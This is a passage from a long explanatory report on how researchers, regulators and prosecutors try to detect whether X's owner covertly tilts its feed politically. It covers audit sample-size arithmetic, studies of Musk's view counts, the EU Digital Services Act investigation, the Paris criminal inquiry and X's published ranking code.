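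Right-leaning accounts as a group also gained, whether the feed belonged to a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. Efstratiou and colleagues adjusted for other differences between accounts, including the type of verification, how often an account's tweets stirred up conflict, and whether Musk had replied to or retweeted it. The advantage of right-leaning accounts over neutral ones disappeared, but left-leaning accounts still lost ground. They conclude that right-leaning accounts probably gained because of their behavior and Musk's attention, but do not claim to have proved the cause.

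The adjustment for Musk's attention is debatable if the question is whether the owner steered the feed. He had interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts in the sample, about twice as many as expected if politics made no difference, and with 28 of the left-leaning ones, about half as many as expected. If a boost to his account also put posts by the people he replied to into more feeds, his attention was one way he influenced the feed, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect an investigator wants to measure.

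The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline. Comparing a ranked feed with it shows the effect of the whole ranking system, but not which part somebody ordered. The chronological feed can even contain the results of earlier steering, since Gauthier and colleagues found that people keep following accounts the algorithm introduced to them. Ye and colleagues point out that about half of a "For you" feed comes from accounts the user doesn't follow, and those posts have no chronological version to compare with.

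Volunteers are rarely typical users, and there are seldom enough of them. About 77 percent of Milli's participants leaned left. Of the 6,043 people who completed Gauthier's first survey, 784 went on to run the browser extension. In Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi's *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023), the far-left group had 51 people. The algorithm amplified tweets from their far-left friends by an estimated 21.8 percent, with a plausible range of 5 to 43 percent.

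### How many feeds an auditor needs

The number of volunteers an auditor needs depends on the size of the tilt. In Gauthier's data, conservative posts made up 14.6 percent of chronological feeds and 17.1 percent of algorithmic ones. An auditor could look for a rise of that size in a ranked feed by comparing one group of users before a suspected change with another group after it.

Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a change that is real (the study's power). On the bell curve, these standards correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, the number of posts needed in each group is

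n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

With 0.146 and 0.171, the first factor is about 7.85, the bracketed sum is 0.266 and the divisor is 0.025², or 0.000625, which gives about 3,350 posts per group.

This number is right only if every post comes from a different person. Posts in the same feed resemble each other, since someone who follows conservative politicians will see many conservative posts, so 100 posts from one user give an auditor less information than 100 posts from different users. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size n by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of posts per user and ρ is the correlation between posts in the same feed. With 100 posts per user and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the auditor needs about 36,500 posts per group, or 365 users.

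| Change in a viewpoint's share of posts | Posts per group, if independent | Users per group, at 100 posts each |
|---|---|---|
| From 14.6 to 17.1 percent | 3,350 | 365 |
| From 14.6 to 15.1 percent | 79,400 | 8,650 |
| From 4 to 4.5 percent | 25,500 | 2,800 |
| From 14.6 to 17.1 percent, for one user in ten | 315,000 | 34,400 |

The third row describes the owner in the earlier example who gained 50 million views a day. The last row shows why targeting helps an owner hide. If the tilt reaches only a tenth of users and the auditor does not know which ones, the average rise across the sample shrinks to a quarter of a point.

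The assumed correlation of 0.1 is probably too low. In the algorithmic feeds that Gauthier and colleagues recorded, 9.3 percent of political posts were conservative for Democrats and 54.2 percent for Republicans and independents. If half of everyone's feed is political, that gap implies a correlation of about 0.09, before counting differences between people in the same party. A correlation of 0.2 would raise the first row's figure from 365 users to about 700.

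Comparing two feeds from the same person takes far fewer participants than comparing feeds from different people, because differences between them largely cancel out. But this reveals only steering that affects one feed and not the other, so it would miss an owner who demoted a subject in both.

Auditors also have to label posts as conservative or liberal, and with this many posts they usually use AI models to do it. The model that Pecher and colleagues used agreed with human labels on the stance of 94 percent of political videos in a test. If its errors are random, they mostly make a real difference harder to detect. If they are more common on one side, and the mix of posts changes for some other reason, they can make a tilt appear where there is none.

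### Lost data and legal threats

Outsiders have also lost much of the data they used to have. Twitter's API never provided users' algorithmic feeds, according to Duskin and colleagues. Researchers could use it to collect public posts and their counts through a programme for academics, but the company restricted that programme after Musk bought Twitter. Efstratiou and colleagues note that YouTube's API no longer has the functions that once made its recommendations easy to audit. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to track which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram.

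Companies have threatened researchers too. In October 2020 Facebook told a team at New York University to shut down Ad Observer, a browser extension through which volunteers shared the political ads they saw. In August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy and cited its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, but the commission replied that the settlement did not prevent it from allowing good-faith research.

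In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published reports on hate speech on the platform, accusing it of collecting data in breach of X's terms. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024 and wrote that it was about punishing the group for its speech. The group still had to pay for lawyers, and an academic with a small grant might reasonably choose another subject to avoid that expense.

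The loss of data hurts comparisons over time the most. A researcher who starts collecting data after a suspected change has no earlier data for comparison. European law gives some researchers a right to request platforms' data, but a request cannot recover feeds that nobody saved.

### Musk's reach in July 2024

Public counts, such as a post's views, are the easiest data to collect because anyone can see them. Musk endorsed Donald Trump shortly after a gunman shot at Trump on 13 July 2024. The Australian researchers Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic later noticed that Musk's posts had begun to reach many more people at about that time.

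They collected the counts for posts by Musk and other prominent political accounts from 1 January to 25 October 2024. To find the date of the change, they used CUSUM, which adds up how far each count lies above or below the average. A lasting rise shows up as a bend in the running total. They then compared Musk's change with that of the other accounts, using a difference-in-differences analysis, which is meant to remove the effect of anything that affected all the accounts.

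| | Musk's posts | Other prominent accounts | Musk's growth relative to theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | about 1.5 times |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | about 1.3 times |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | about 1.2 times |

The percentages come from Graham and Andrejevic (2024). The last column divides Musk's growth factor by the other accounts', so for views it is 2.38 ÷ 1.57. This is a fairer comparison than the raw numbers because an account that starts with more views will gain more from any general rise in traffic, even if nobody favours it. Musk's average view count was already about 4.4 million higher than the others' and then rose by about 6.4 million more than theirs, according to *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024).

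Views of Musk's posts grew more than likes did, relative to the other accounts. A boost that showed his posts to less interested people would have this effect, and so would curious visitors coming to see what he had said about the shooting.

Graham and Andrejevic also compared five Republican-leaning accounts with five Democratic-leaning ones, using 56,184 posts, and found a break on 14 July. The Republican-leaning accounts gained more views, but they had been ahead before July, and retweets did not differ significantly between the two groups.

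The main problem is that other major news broke around the same time. The shooting and the endorsement came on the same day, the Republican convention opened on 15 July, and Biden withdrew from the race on 21 July. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* points out that the paper never mentions the shooting. It also notes that the Democratic accounts all belonged to politicians, while the Republican ones belonged to commentators and Donald Trump Jr., who may well draw a different response to breaking news. Comparing Musk's account with others removes only the effects that all of them share equally, and Musk had just become a central figure in the news.

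The timing therefore fits both explanations. An owner who wanted to help a candidate might well start on the day he endorsed him, but public interest in the owner would also jump that day. Graham and Andrejevic wrote that without access to the company "it is impossible to know for sure", though they thought it would be surprising if Musk were not tilting X towards Trump. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who read the paper, told Iyer that the data could not show whether the jump was intentional or "a quirk of a warped algorithm".

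Outside data could have narrowed down the cause of the jump in Musk's view counts. If interest in him rose as sharply in web searches or on other networks, X's ranking system would be a less likely explanation. *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (2024) tracks the effects of the February 2023 boost on Twitter and elsewhere, and argues that such comparisons could reveal subtler changes. Another test would compare Musk with other well-known people who suddenly became news. If their view counts usually rise 1.5 times as much as everyone else's, Musk's jump is unremarkable.

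### Explanations that need no order

Some of X's rightward skew is older than Musk's ownership. Before he bought the company, Twitter ran an experiment with about two million people, keeping a random group on the chronological feed while the rest got the algorithm. Huszár and colleagues, a team of Twitter staff and academics, used it to measure political amplification and published the results in 2022. A tweet counted as seen if at least half of it was on the screen for half a second. Amplification was 100 percent if a party's tweets reached twice as many people with the algorithm as without it. The algorithm favoured the political right in six of the seven countries studied, all except Germany, according to The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds*.

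Musk cannot have ordered that skew. The finding is unusually reliable because the owner at the time had randomised its own users and let researchers see the results. But it does not show how much skew Musk's company added later. Measuring that would require repeating the study on today's feed, and only X has a suitable group of users.

Much of the rest comes from the accounts people follow. In Duskin's audit, the politics of the accounts a test account followed predicted its feed's slant better than the algorithm did. The algorithm still shifted feeds slightly to the right for left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning accounts. The audit ran from September to November 2022, spanning Musk's takeover on 28 October.

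Another explanation is that X promotes whatever people react to. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues published evidence for this in *PNAS* in August 2026, in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. (Ziv Epstein led this study; Robert Epstein ran the experiments on search engines and targeted messages.) The team recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, asked them about their values, and collected their feeds with a browser extension. A language model judged which of 19 basic values, such as tradition or caring, each post expressed.

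Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but posts that X's algorithm moved up tended to go against them (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second study, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and slightly positive for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues think replies may be responsible. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but Democrats' replies went slightly more often to posts that clashed with their values. Replies were only 6.8 percent of engagement, but X's published code from 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. So a Democrat who argues with a conservative post may cause the system to show them more such posts, then argue with those too. The results in Milli, Carroll and colleagues' *Engagement,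 user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) are consistent with this. The political tweets that the algorithm chose were angrier and more hostile to the other side, and users were less likely to prefer them.

This could produce a partisan gap without anyone at X wanting one. But the researchers did not test the mechanism experimentally, and their engagement data cover only 961 actions by 149 people. They also studied only how X reorders posts from accounts people follow, so they would have missed a tilt in posts from other accounts. In *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026), Ziv Epstein said the gap might come from the amount of right-wing content on X or from differences in how the two parties' supporters react, but that he did not want to speculate. He also told Stanford HAI that the paper was not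 meant to assign blame.

Even if a party gains reach because its posts draw more replies, the owner may still be steering, since the company decides how much replies count in ranking and could keep that weight high to help that party.

### What insiders can add

Usually only someone inside the company can show what the owner knew. The best-known example is Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, who copied thousands of pages of internal documents and in 2021 gave them to journalists, Congress and the US financial regulator. They included research on Instagram's effect on teenagers. According to Solarova and colleagues, this research showed that the company knew content about appearance worsened teenage girls' body image and self-esteem, yet its algorithms went on amplifying it. Facebook said that press reports had misrepresented the research.

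An audit with test accounts could have found that Instagram showed such posts to girls, but not that Facebook had studied the harm. The documents are therefore strong evidence that Facebook knew about the harm, but much weaker evidence that it intended it, because it had a commercial reason to keep people looking at the app and no reason to want them unhappy.

Leaks give an incomplete picture because employees see only their own part of a company, and the person who leaks documents chooses which to copy. A change that only two or three people know about may never leak.

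Leaks and outside measurement work best together. Auditors can learn from a leak which accounts and dates to examine, then use saved feeds to check whether the change reached users. The boost of February 2023 is the only case here with both kinds of evidence, and that was luck, since Milli's team was collecting feeds for another purpose. A permanent panel of volunteers who donate their feeds every week would allow this check for any date a leaker named.

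### Telling an aim from a side effect

The competing explanations predict different things, and some of the differences are visible from outside.

| Explanation | What outsiders should see | Internal record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner boosted certain accounts | Those accounts reach more people than others with similar followers, topics and engagement | The list of accounts, the multiplier and who approved it |
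| The system rewards engagement | Accounts on either side that provoke as many replies gain as much | Tests of other reply weights, and the reasons for the choice |
| People follow like-minded accounts | Most of the lean disappears when users follow similar accounts | Feeds ranked again for users with the same follows |
| A news event raised interest | Interest rises on other platforms too, then fades with the news | Ranking settings that stayed the same across the date |

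The strongest sign of a boost that outsiders can find is a sudden gain in reach that is limited to a few accounts and that their followers and engagement cannot explain. It is not proof, because outsiders cannot see everything the ranking system uses. If the gain is only a side effect of ranking by engagement, accounts with similar engagement should benefit similarly, whatever their politics. If a left-leaning account starts to draw as many replies as a right-leaning one but gets much less reach, engagement alone does not explain the difference.

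What a company gives up in a decision can sometimes reveal its motive. Suppose a company tests three weights for replies when ranking posts, and finds that a weight of 5 keeps people on the app longest, while a weight of 20 loses some users but shows more people posts from the owner's preferred party. A company interested only in engagement would choose 5. If it chooses 20 after executives have seen both results, and nobody recorded another reason, the commercial explanation becomes hard to believe. Outsiders would see the weight of 20 but not the test results for 5, so the choice would look to them like an ordinary product decision.

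## What can regulators and prosecutors compel an owner to reveal?

When a company tests several reply weights before choosing one, it keeps the results, and in the European Union (EU) a regulator can demand to see them. The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X, TikTok, Facebook, YouTube and Google Search. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, enforces those rules and can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach, and up to 1 percent for supplying false or misleading information.

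### What the Digital Services Act reaches

No article of the DSA forbids an owner from skewing a feed for political ends, so the Commission would have to bring such a case under broader duties. Article 34 requires companies to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, including harm to elections and public debate, and to consider how their ranking systems contribute to those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find.

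Article 34 also requires companies to consider "intentional manipulation of their service". An owner's secret boost would fit those words, but the examples given, inauthentic use and automated exploitation, are methods of outside operators. Like Meta's policy and the DISARM catalogue, the DSA seems to have been written with outsiders in mind.

The Commission has read these articles broadly. It treats addictive design as a systemic risk although the DSA neither defines nor prohibits it, as Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design* points out. In November 2026 it directly targeted the effects of a ranking system. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches videos about sadness or body image is shown more and more of them. The Commission did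 not have to show that TikTok intended this. It could probably treat a politically tilted feed the same way, but such a finding would not establish the owner's purpose.

The company also writes its own risk assessment, and an owner who has ordered a covert boost is unlikely to disclose the boost there. The assessment may omit even publicly visible risks. None of X's three yearly reports assessed Grok, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

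Article 27 addresses concealment more directly. It requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their ranking systems in their terms and conditions. A company that secretly boosts certain politicians has arguably left out a main parameter, but it could reply that the boost is only one multiplier among hundreds and so not a main one.

The Commission's powers to investigate are much stronger than these duties to report.

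| Power | What it reaches | Weakness against a covert boost |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 34 and 35: risk assessment and mitigation | The company's own account of its risks and remedies | The company decides what to write |
| Article 37: yearly outside audit | Whether the company meets its duties under the DSA | The company hires the auditor |
| Article 40: data access | Internal data for regulators and vetted researchers, and explanations of how ranking systems work and how the company tests them | Somebody has to know what to ask for |
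| Article 69: inspections | Offices, records, computer systems and answers from staff | Records and staff may be outside the EU |
| Article 72: monitoring | Databases and algorithms, with outside experts to examine them, and orders to keep documents | Deleted records and spoken instructions are out of reach |

Articles 40, 69 and 72 of the DSA give the Commission access to evidence of deliberate steering. It could ask for every change to the ranking weights in a given month, with the tests and approvals behind each one. It could also have the company explain what a feed would have looked like with a particular multiplier switched off, which outsiders cannot find out. But it has to justify its requests as checks on compliance with the DSA, and it cannot search an office in Texas.

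### Who picks and pays the auditor

Under Article 37 of the DSA, the platform chooses the audit firm and pays for the audit. The firm may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the year before the audit, may not audit it for more than ten consecutive years, and may not charge a fee that depends on the result. Financial auditing has a similar arrangement, and a firm that displeases its client may lose the business.

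Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. The auditors followed a standard derived from financial auditing. They inspected documents and code samples, watched staff carry out procedures, interviewed managers, sought confirmation from third parties and repeated some procedures themselves. These methods suit a system that stays the same, such as a rule that two people must sign every payment, but a ranking system changes constantly and treats each user differently.

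The reports differed widely in method and technical depth, partly because the DSA does not define terms such as the "most significant" criteria in a ranking system. Some auditors relied heavily on what the platforms told them, which can lead to serious errors. Earlier research had found that TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34 percent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that TikTok provides explanations would have missed this.

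Solarova and colleagues recommend that auditors simulate users and record what the platform shows them. This would have caught TikTok's false explanations, but it has the same limits as any sock-puppet audit when the platform is covertly boosting content. An auditor with access to the code and the change log is better placed to detect a covert boost than one with a thousand test accounts, provided that the auditor reads the log and the company has not deliberately chosen one who won't.

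### How researchers' access has worked

Article 40 gives researchers two routes to platform data. The older one covers public data, such as posts and their view counts, and companies have resisted it. The Commission fined X partly because its terms forbade independent collection of public data and its application process made access harder still (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also made access to public data too burdensome.

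The second route, for vetted researchers, opened on 29 October 2025 and gives access to internal data. A researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and show that the project concerns systemic risks in the EU. The researcher applies to a national regulator. The regulator of the country where the platform has its European base, usually Ireland, makes the final decision and sends the platform a request. The platform may ask for changes to the request if it does not hold the data or if disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets.

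The Commission's rules for this route list the results of companies' own randomised tests as an example of data that researchers may request. Those results would show whether a company gave up engagement to help a party. But an application can take months, and researchers must describe the data before seeing it, which is hard when they are looking for a secret rule. Most of the disputes known so far concern public data, so the vetted route is still largely untested as a way to detect steering by an owner.

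### X as the test case

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023. In January 2025, while Elon Musk was publicly intervening in European politics, about fifty members of the European Parliament pressed the Commission to act on suspicions that X had manipulated its algorithms to shape public debate, according to Agence Europe's *After Elon Musk's actions, Commission announces it is stepping up its investigation*. On 17 January the Commission demanded X's internal documents on its ranking system and recent changes to it, ordered X to preserve records of algorithm changes throughout 2025, and sought access to some of its technical interfaces. The inquiry also covered the prominence X gave to certain accounts, according to Armangau (2025), *European Commission seeks more information from X on algorithms*.

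The order to preserve records may be the most useful of the three measures, because a company otherwise has no duty to keep every old settings file for outsiders. From January 2025, anyone at X who deleted the record of a ranking change took a legal risk. The order could not recover records from July 2024, when views of Musk's posts jumped, unless X had kept them.

The €120 million fine of December 2025 came out of the same proceedings, but it concerned the paid checkmark, the advertising archive and researchers' access to public data. These charges were easier to prove than one about ranking, which depends on what X's internal documents contain and mean, because anyone can buy a checkmark or try to search an archive.

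By the time of the fine, X was replacing the ranking system that the Commission had been studying. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* reports that on 26 January 2026 the Commission extended its inquiry to the risks of all X's ranking systems, including the announced switch to one based on Grok. It also opened a separate investigation into Grok itself, after the chatbot produced sexualised images of real people. The Commission had already ordered X to keep internal Grok documents until the end of 2026, according to the Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok*. These documents could include instructions given to a Grok model that rates posts, which is one place an owner could hide a political preference.

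In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to repair the breaches over advertising and data access. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will improve its advertising archive, give eligible researchers free access to public data, process their applications faster and stop forbidding them to scrape. X has six months to make these changes and must then submit an outside audit of them. The Board for Digital Services, made up of the national regulators, had judged X's audit measures, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

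X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine. Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X in that case, and that the Commission said it was ready to defend its decision. The Grok investigation was still open in early December. The Commission has announced no finding on whether X biased its feed, nearly three years after the proceedings began and almost two after it demanded the ranking documents. The delay could mean that the investigation found nothing, that it found something hard to prove, or that political pressure has slowed it.

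### The Paris criminal inquiry

French prosecutors investigated the same suspicion as a possible crime. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) summarises two reports about X that they received on 12 January 2025. One came from Éric Bothorel, a member of parliament from President Macron's party, who complained of a narrower range of voices on X, unexplained changes to the algorithm and Musk's personal interventions in running the platform. The other came from a cybersecurity director in the French public administration, who said a major change to the algorithm had brought a surge of hateful content and skewed democratic debate.

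In July 2025 the prosecutors handed the investigation to the gendarmerie. The suspected offences included "tampering with the functioning of an automated data processing system" as part of an organised group, and fraudulent extraction of data from such a system. On 19 July they asked X for its recommendation algorithm.

X refused two days later, saying it had a legal right to do so. ThePrint's *X says it won’t cooperate with ‘politically motivated’ French probe* reports its objections. X said that the inquiry distorted French law to serve a political agenda and restrict free speech, that Bothorel's allegation of foreign interference was "completely false", and that organised-crime charges could let police tap its employees' personal devices. It also said that prosecutors wanted real-time data on users' posts and planned to give the data to two researchers hostile to X, David Chavalarias and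 Maziyar Panahi. Both had worked on the 2023 crowdsourced audit of Twitter.

The prosecutors said they had asked only for the algorithm and had offered a secure channel with confidential access. Panahi denied taking part in the investigation and said somebody had named him by mistake. X stood by its statement.

If X's account was accurate, it had a fair objection to the expert witnesses, who had already published criticism of the company and would have examined its code. But the usual remedy is to dispute the choice of expert, and X withheld the algorithm altogether.

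The tampering charge raises a harder legal question, which is whether a company can tamper with a system it owns. The charge comes from a 1988 French law against computer fraud, whose obvious target is an intruder who makes someone else's system misbehave. If a court decided that a company can, the charge would fit owner steering better than anything in the DSA, because prosecutors would be alleging a deliberate act by particular people, though they would also have to prove it.

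The inquiry then widened to include Grok's posts denying the Holocaust, which is a crime in France, and its sexual deepfakes. In February 2026 investigators searched X's Paris offices and summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. Musk did not appear, and X called the search "staged" and denied any wrongdoing. A search in Paris can turn up emails and contracts, but the ranking weights and the people who set them are probably in the United States.

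The prosecutors needed American help for that, but the Justice Department wrote in April that it would not assist what it called a "politically charged criminal proceeding", according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Petrequin's *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk* (2026). The Paris office replied that it had no knowledge of the letter and stressed its independence (CP24, *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe*, 2026).

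On 6 May 2026 the prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which puts independent investigating judges in charge. The Parquet de Paris (2026), the city's public prosecutor's office, listed nine suspected offences. Several concern data, including unlawful collection of personal data, inadequate security and breach of the secrecy of correspondence. Another, falsifying the operation of a data-processing system, is most closely connected to the original complaints about ranking. The office asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a status for suspects that is well short of conviction. If they failed to answer a summons, the judges could issue a warrant that would also place them under formal investigation.

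*Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reported that at the end of August Johanna Brousse, the head of the Paris cybercrime section, was calling in a forthcoming book for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. This suggests that the judges had not yet agreed. It was also odd for a prosecutor to publish this while the case was with the judges, and it gives X another argument that the inquiry is personal.

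### How the Commission proved its case against Google

A regulator has proved that a platform favoured its own service in its rankings, though for commercial reasons and under a different law. In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for abusing its dominance in search to promote its price-comparison service, now called Google Shopping. Google put this service at or near the top of the results and exempted it from rules in its ordinary ranking system that demoted rival comparison sites.

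The Commission used 5.2 terabytes of real Google search results, covering about 1.7 billion queries, along with internal documents, traffic figures and experiments on how people click. On average, even the highest-ranked rival appeared only on the fourth page of results. The first result on page two got about 1 percent of clicks. When experimenters swapped the first and third results, the one moved down lost about half its clicks, so clicks depended on position as well as the quality of the link. Google lost two appeals, the second at the EU's Court of Justice in September 2024.

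NetLab suggested that Google had tilted its search results in Brazil, but it lacked this kind of comparison. The Commission knew where rivals ranked, which rules put them there, and that Google was exempt from those rules.

The Commission's case against Google was easier than a political one would be because the beneficiary was a named Google product, its rivals had complained and kept traffic records, and the practice lasted for years. The abuse was also illegal under competition law whatever the motive, so the Commission did not need to show what Google's executives were thinking. No competition law protects a politician's share of a feed. A platform may also demote a politician for only seven weeks, while the Commission took nearly seven years to reach its decision on Google.

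Private plaintiffs may now be able to obtain some of the same evidence. On 16 June 2026, in a case about Coyote, a driving app that warns users about road checks, the Court of Justice ruled that an operator controls information if its algorithm decides, in the operator's own interest, which information people see and in what order. The operator can then lose the legal protection that European law gives to neutral hosts. *Online platform liability and algorithms* (2026), by Dreyfus, a law firm that represents trademark owners, argues that plaintiffs can use evidence of ranking and promotion to challenge a platform's claim to neutrality. Trade secrets would not necessarily prevent this, because courts can examine algorithms in confidence. The ruling interprets an older directive, not the DSA, but the DSA has a similar rule. The ruling may also give owners a new reason to hide steering, since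 they could lose the protection by admitting to it.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act 2023 lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, demand documents, appoint an expert to report on a company at the company's expense, and require a demonstration of an algorithm as it runs. Ofcom can also fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. But it may use these powers only for its duties under the Act, which mainly concern illegal content and the protection of children, so it usually could not use them to investigate a secret boost for lawful political posts. An owner who steers a feed for a foreign state might be an exception, because foreign interference is among the offences that platforms must guard against.

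British researchers have no working equivalent of Article 40. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to create, through regulations, a right of access for research into online safety. Researchers could not use that right to examine an owner's political preferences unless the regulations went well beyond what the Act's purpose suggests.

The United States has no general law that gives regulators or researchers access to a platform's ranking system. Senators have proposed one, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, in several versions since 2021. American authorities obtain documents through powers meant for other purposes. Congress can subpoena records, which is how Nick Clegg's message about the Hunter Biden story became public. Prosecutors and plaintiffs can demand documents once they have a case. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer questions,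 as it did with nine social media and video companies in December 2020. The resulting staff report, published almost four years later, dealt mostly with how the companies collect and use personal data.

The First Amendment limits what a broader law could require. California passed a law requiring social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. X sued, and in September 2024 a federal appeals court found that those parts of the law probably violated the First Amendment by compelling the company to speak. A law requiring companies to give a regulator raw ranking records in confidence might survive, because it would not make them publish opinions about hate speech, but no American court has settled that question for social media feeds.

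### Do these powers let governments steer platforms?

X's complaint about Paris raises a wider worry that a government able to inspect a company's ranking system can also press the company to change it. The governments involved are not neutral. In October 2026 the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, accused Musk of harassment campaigns against European leaders meant to shape domestic politics, and warned of interference in France's 2027 presidential election, according to Daily Sabah's *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling* (2026). Barrot's party may lose that election, so he has an interest in what X shows French voters. Washington has an interest as well. Musk had supported the president's election, and Washington's application in the EU court was the second time in three months that the Justice Department had stepped in to defend one of his companies.

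The DSA also gives the Commission some power over how platforms act, as well as the power to inspect them. Article 35 lets it decide that a company's measures against an electoral risk are inadequate, and Article 36 lets it require platforms to take measures during a crisis, although the company chooses which. A company that wants to avoid a fine might demote lawful posts that the Commission seems to dislike, without anyone asking it to. Yandex's front page and the American dispute over COVID-19 posts show how hard it is to tell afterwards whether a company acted on its own judgement or out of fear of the government. China's rules on recommendation algorithms openly combine the power to inspect platforms with power over how they act.

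In the United States, too, investigators have used access powers in ways that look political. After Musk bought Twitter, the Federal Trade Commission, which was enforcing a privacy settlement with the company, demanded the names of the journalists to whom he had opened the company's records, among many other things. A March 2023 report by the House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff called this harassment. The agency had a legitimate reason to ask who had seen users' data, but it is troubling for a government to collect a list of journalists.

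The objection is much stronger against the power to judge what a feed should contain than against the power to obtain records. An order to preserve records of every ranking change for a year favours no party and does not affect how any post is ranked. The records could also clear the company. If X's logs for July 2024 show no change in how it treated Musk's account, they would be its best defence against Graham and Andrejevic's findings.

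If only the Commission sees the records, however, the public has to trust the Commission's account of them, much as it now has to trust X's. Vetted researchers help because they can publish and do not take orders from the regulator. Courts help too, because X can challenge the Commission's decisions before them, and investigating judges have taken over the Paris case from prosecutors, who work under the justice minister's general policy. But the American authorities, who could most easily reach the engineers and the logs, have taken Musk's side, and procedure seems unable to change that.

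## Can published code or technical proof show what a platform really runs?

X has published much of its ranking code without an order from any court or regulator. It first did so at the end of March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and released more in January, May and August 2026. No other major social network has done this. Anyone can now read rules that investigators have to demand from other platforms. But readers can see only the files the company chose to publish, not what runs on the servers that produce the feed.

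### Ranking code from 2023 to 2026

Twitter's 2023 release listed how much each reaction, such as a like or a reply, counted towards a tweet's score. Sol Messing, in an analysis that New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics republished, saw nothing to suggest that the published parts were fake, but he called the release highly redacted. It lacked the trained models that predict the reactions, the data behind them and some important settings, so nobody outside Twitter could rerun the system. The published weights were also soon out of date, as Twitter had changed them once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute published its analysis.

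Readers of Twitter's published code soon found labels that marked authors as Republicans or Democrats. Fortune (2023) reported that, according to comments beside the labels, Twitter used them only to collect statistics, so that a change to the system would not hurt "one group over others". Musk said he had not known about the labels and that they made no sense. Twitter then removed them from the code.

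A label used only for counting doesn't increase anyone's reach. But a company that compares the two parties' reach after every change can use the result to keep them balanced or to protect one party, and the counting code would look the same in both cases. Twitter removed the labels from the public copy of its code, but that didn't show whether it had stopped counting.

On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to publish X's new ranking system within seven days and to repeat this every four weeks (PPC Land, 2026). The code came out on 20 January. It showed how X gathers posts from followed accounts and from strangers, drops those more than a day old and ranks the rest with a model based on Grok's design. Unlike the 2023 release, it left out how much each type of reaction counts towards a post's ranking, "for security reasons". It also left out the trained model and its training data. John Thickstun,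 a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that the release gave a false impression that people could use it to audit X.

Thickstun also pointed out that trained models now make more of the decisions, so even X's own engineers cannot understand those decisions. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, argued from this that Musk no longer needs programmers to write his views into the code, because the model has learned that angry posts hold people's attention, and populist and right-wing accounts post more of them. This is plausible, but the release does not let anyone test it.

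The release of 13 August 2026 was far more useful because it made the published code 10 to 15 times larger and included the reaction weights. X said it wanted users to be able to check whether it was holding back their posts (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). Slashdot quoted Keith Coleman, X's head of product, telling TechCrunch that outsiders could run some of the systems themselves.

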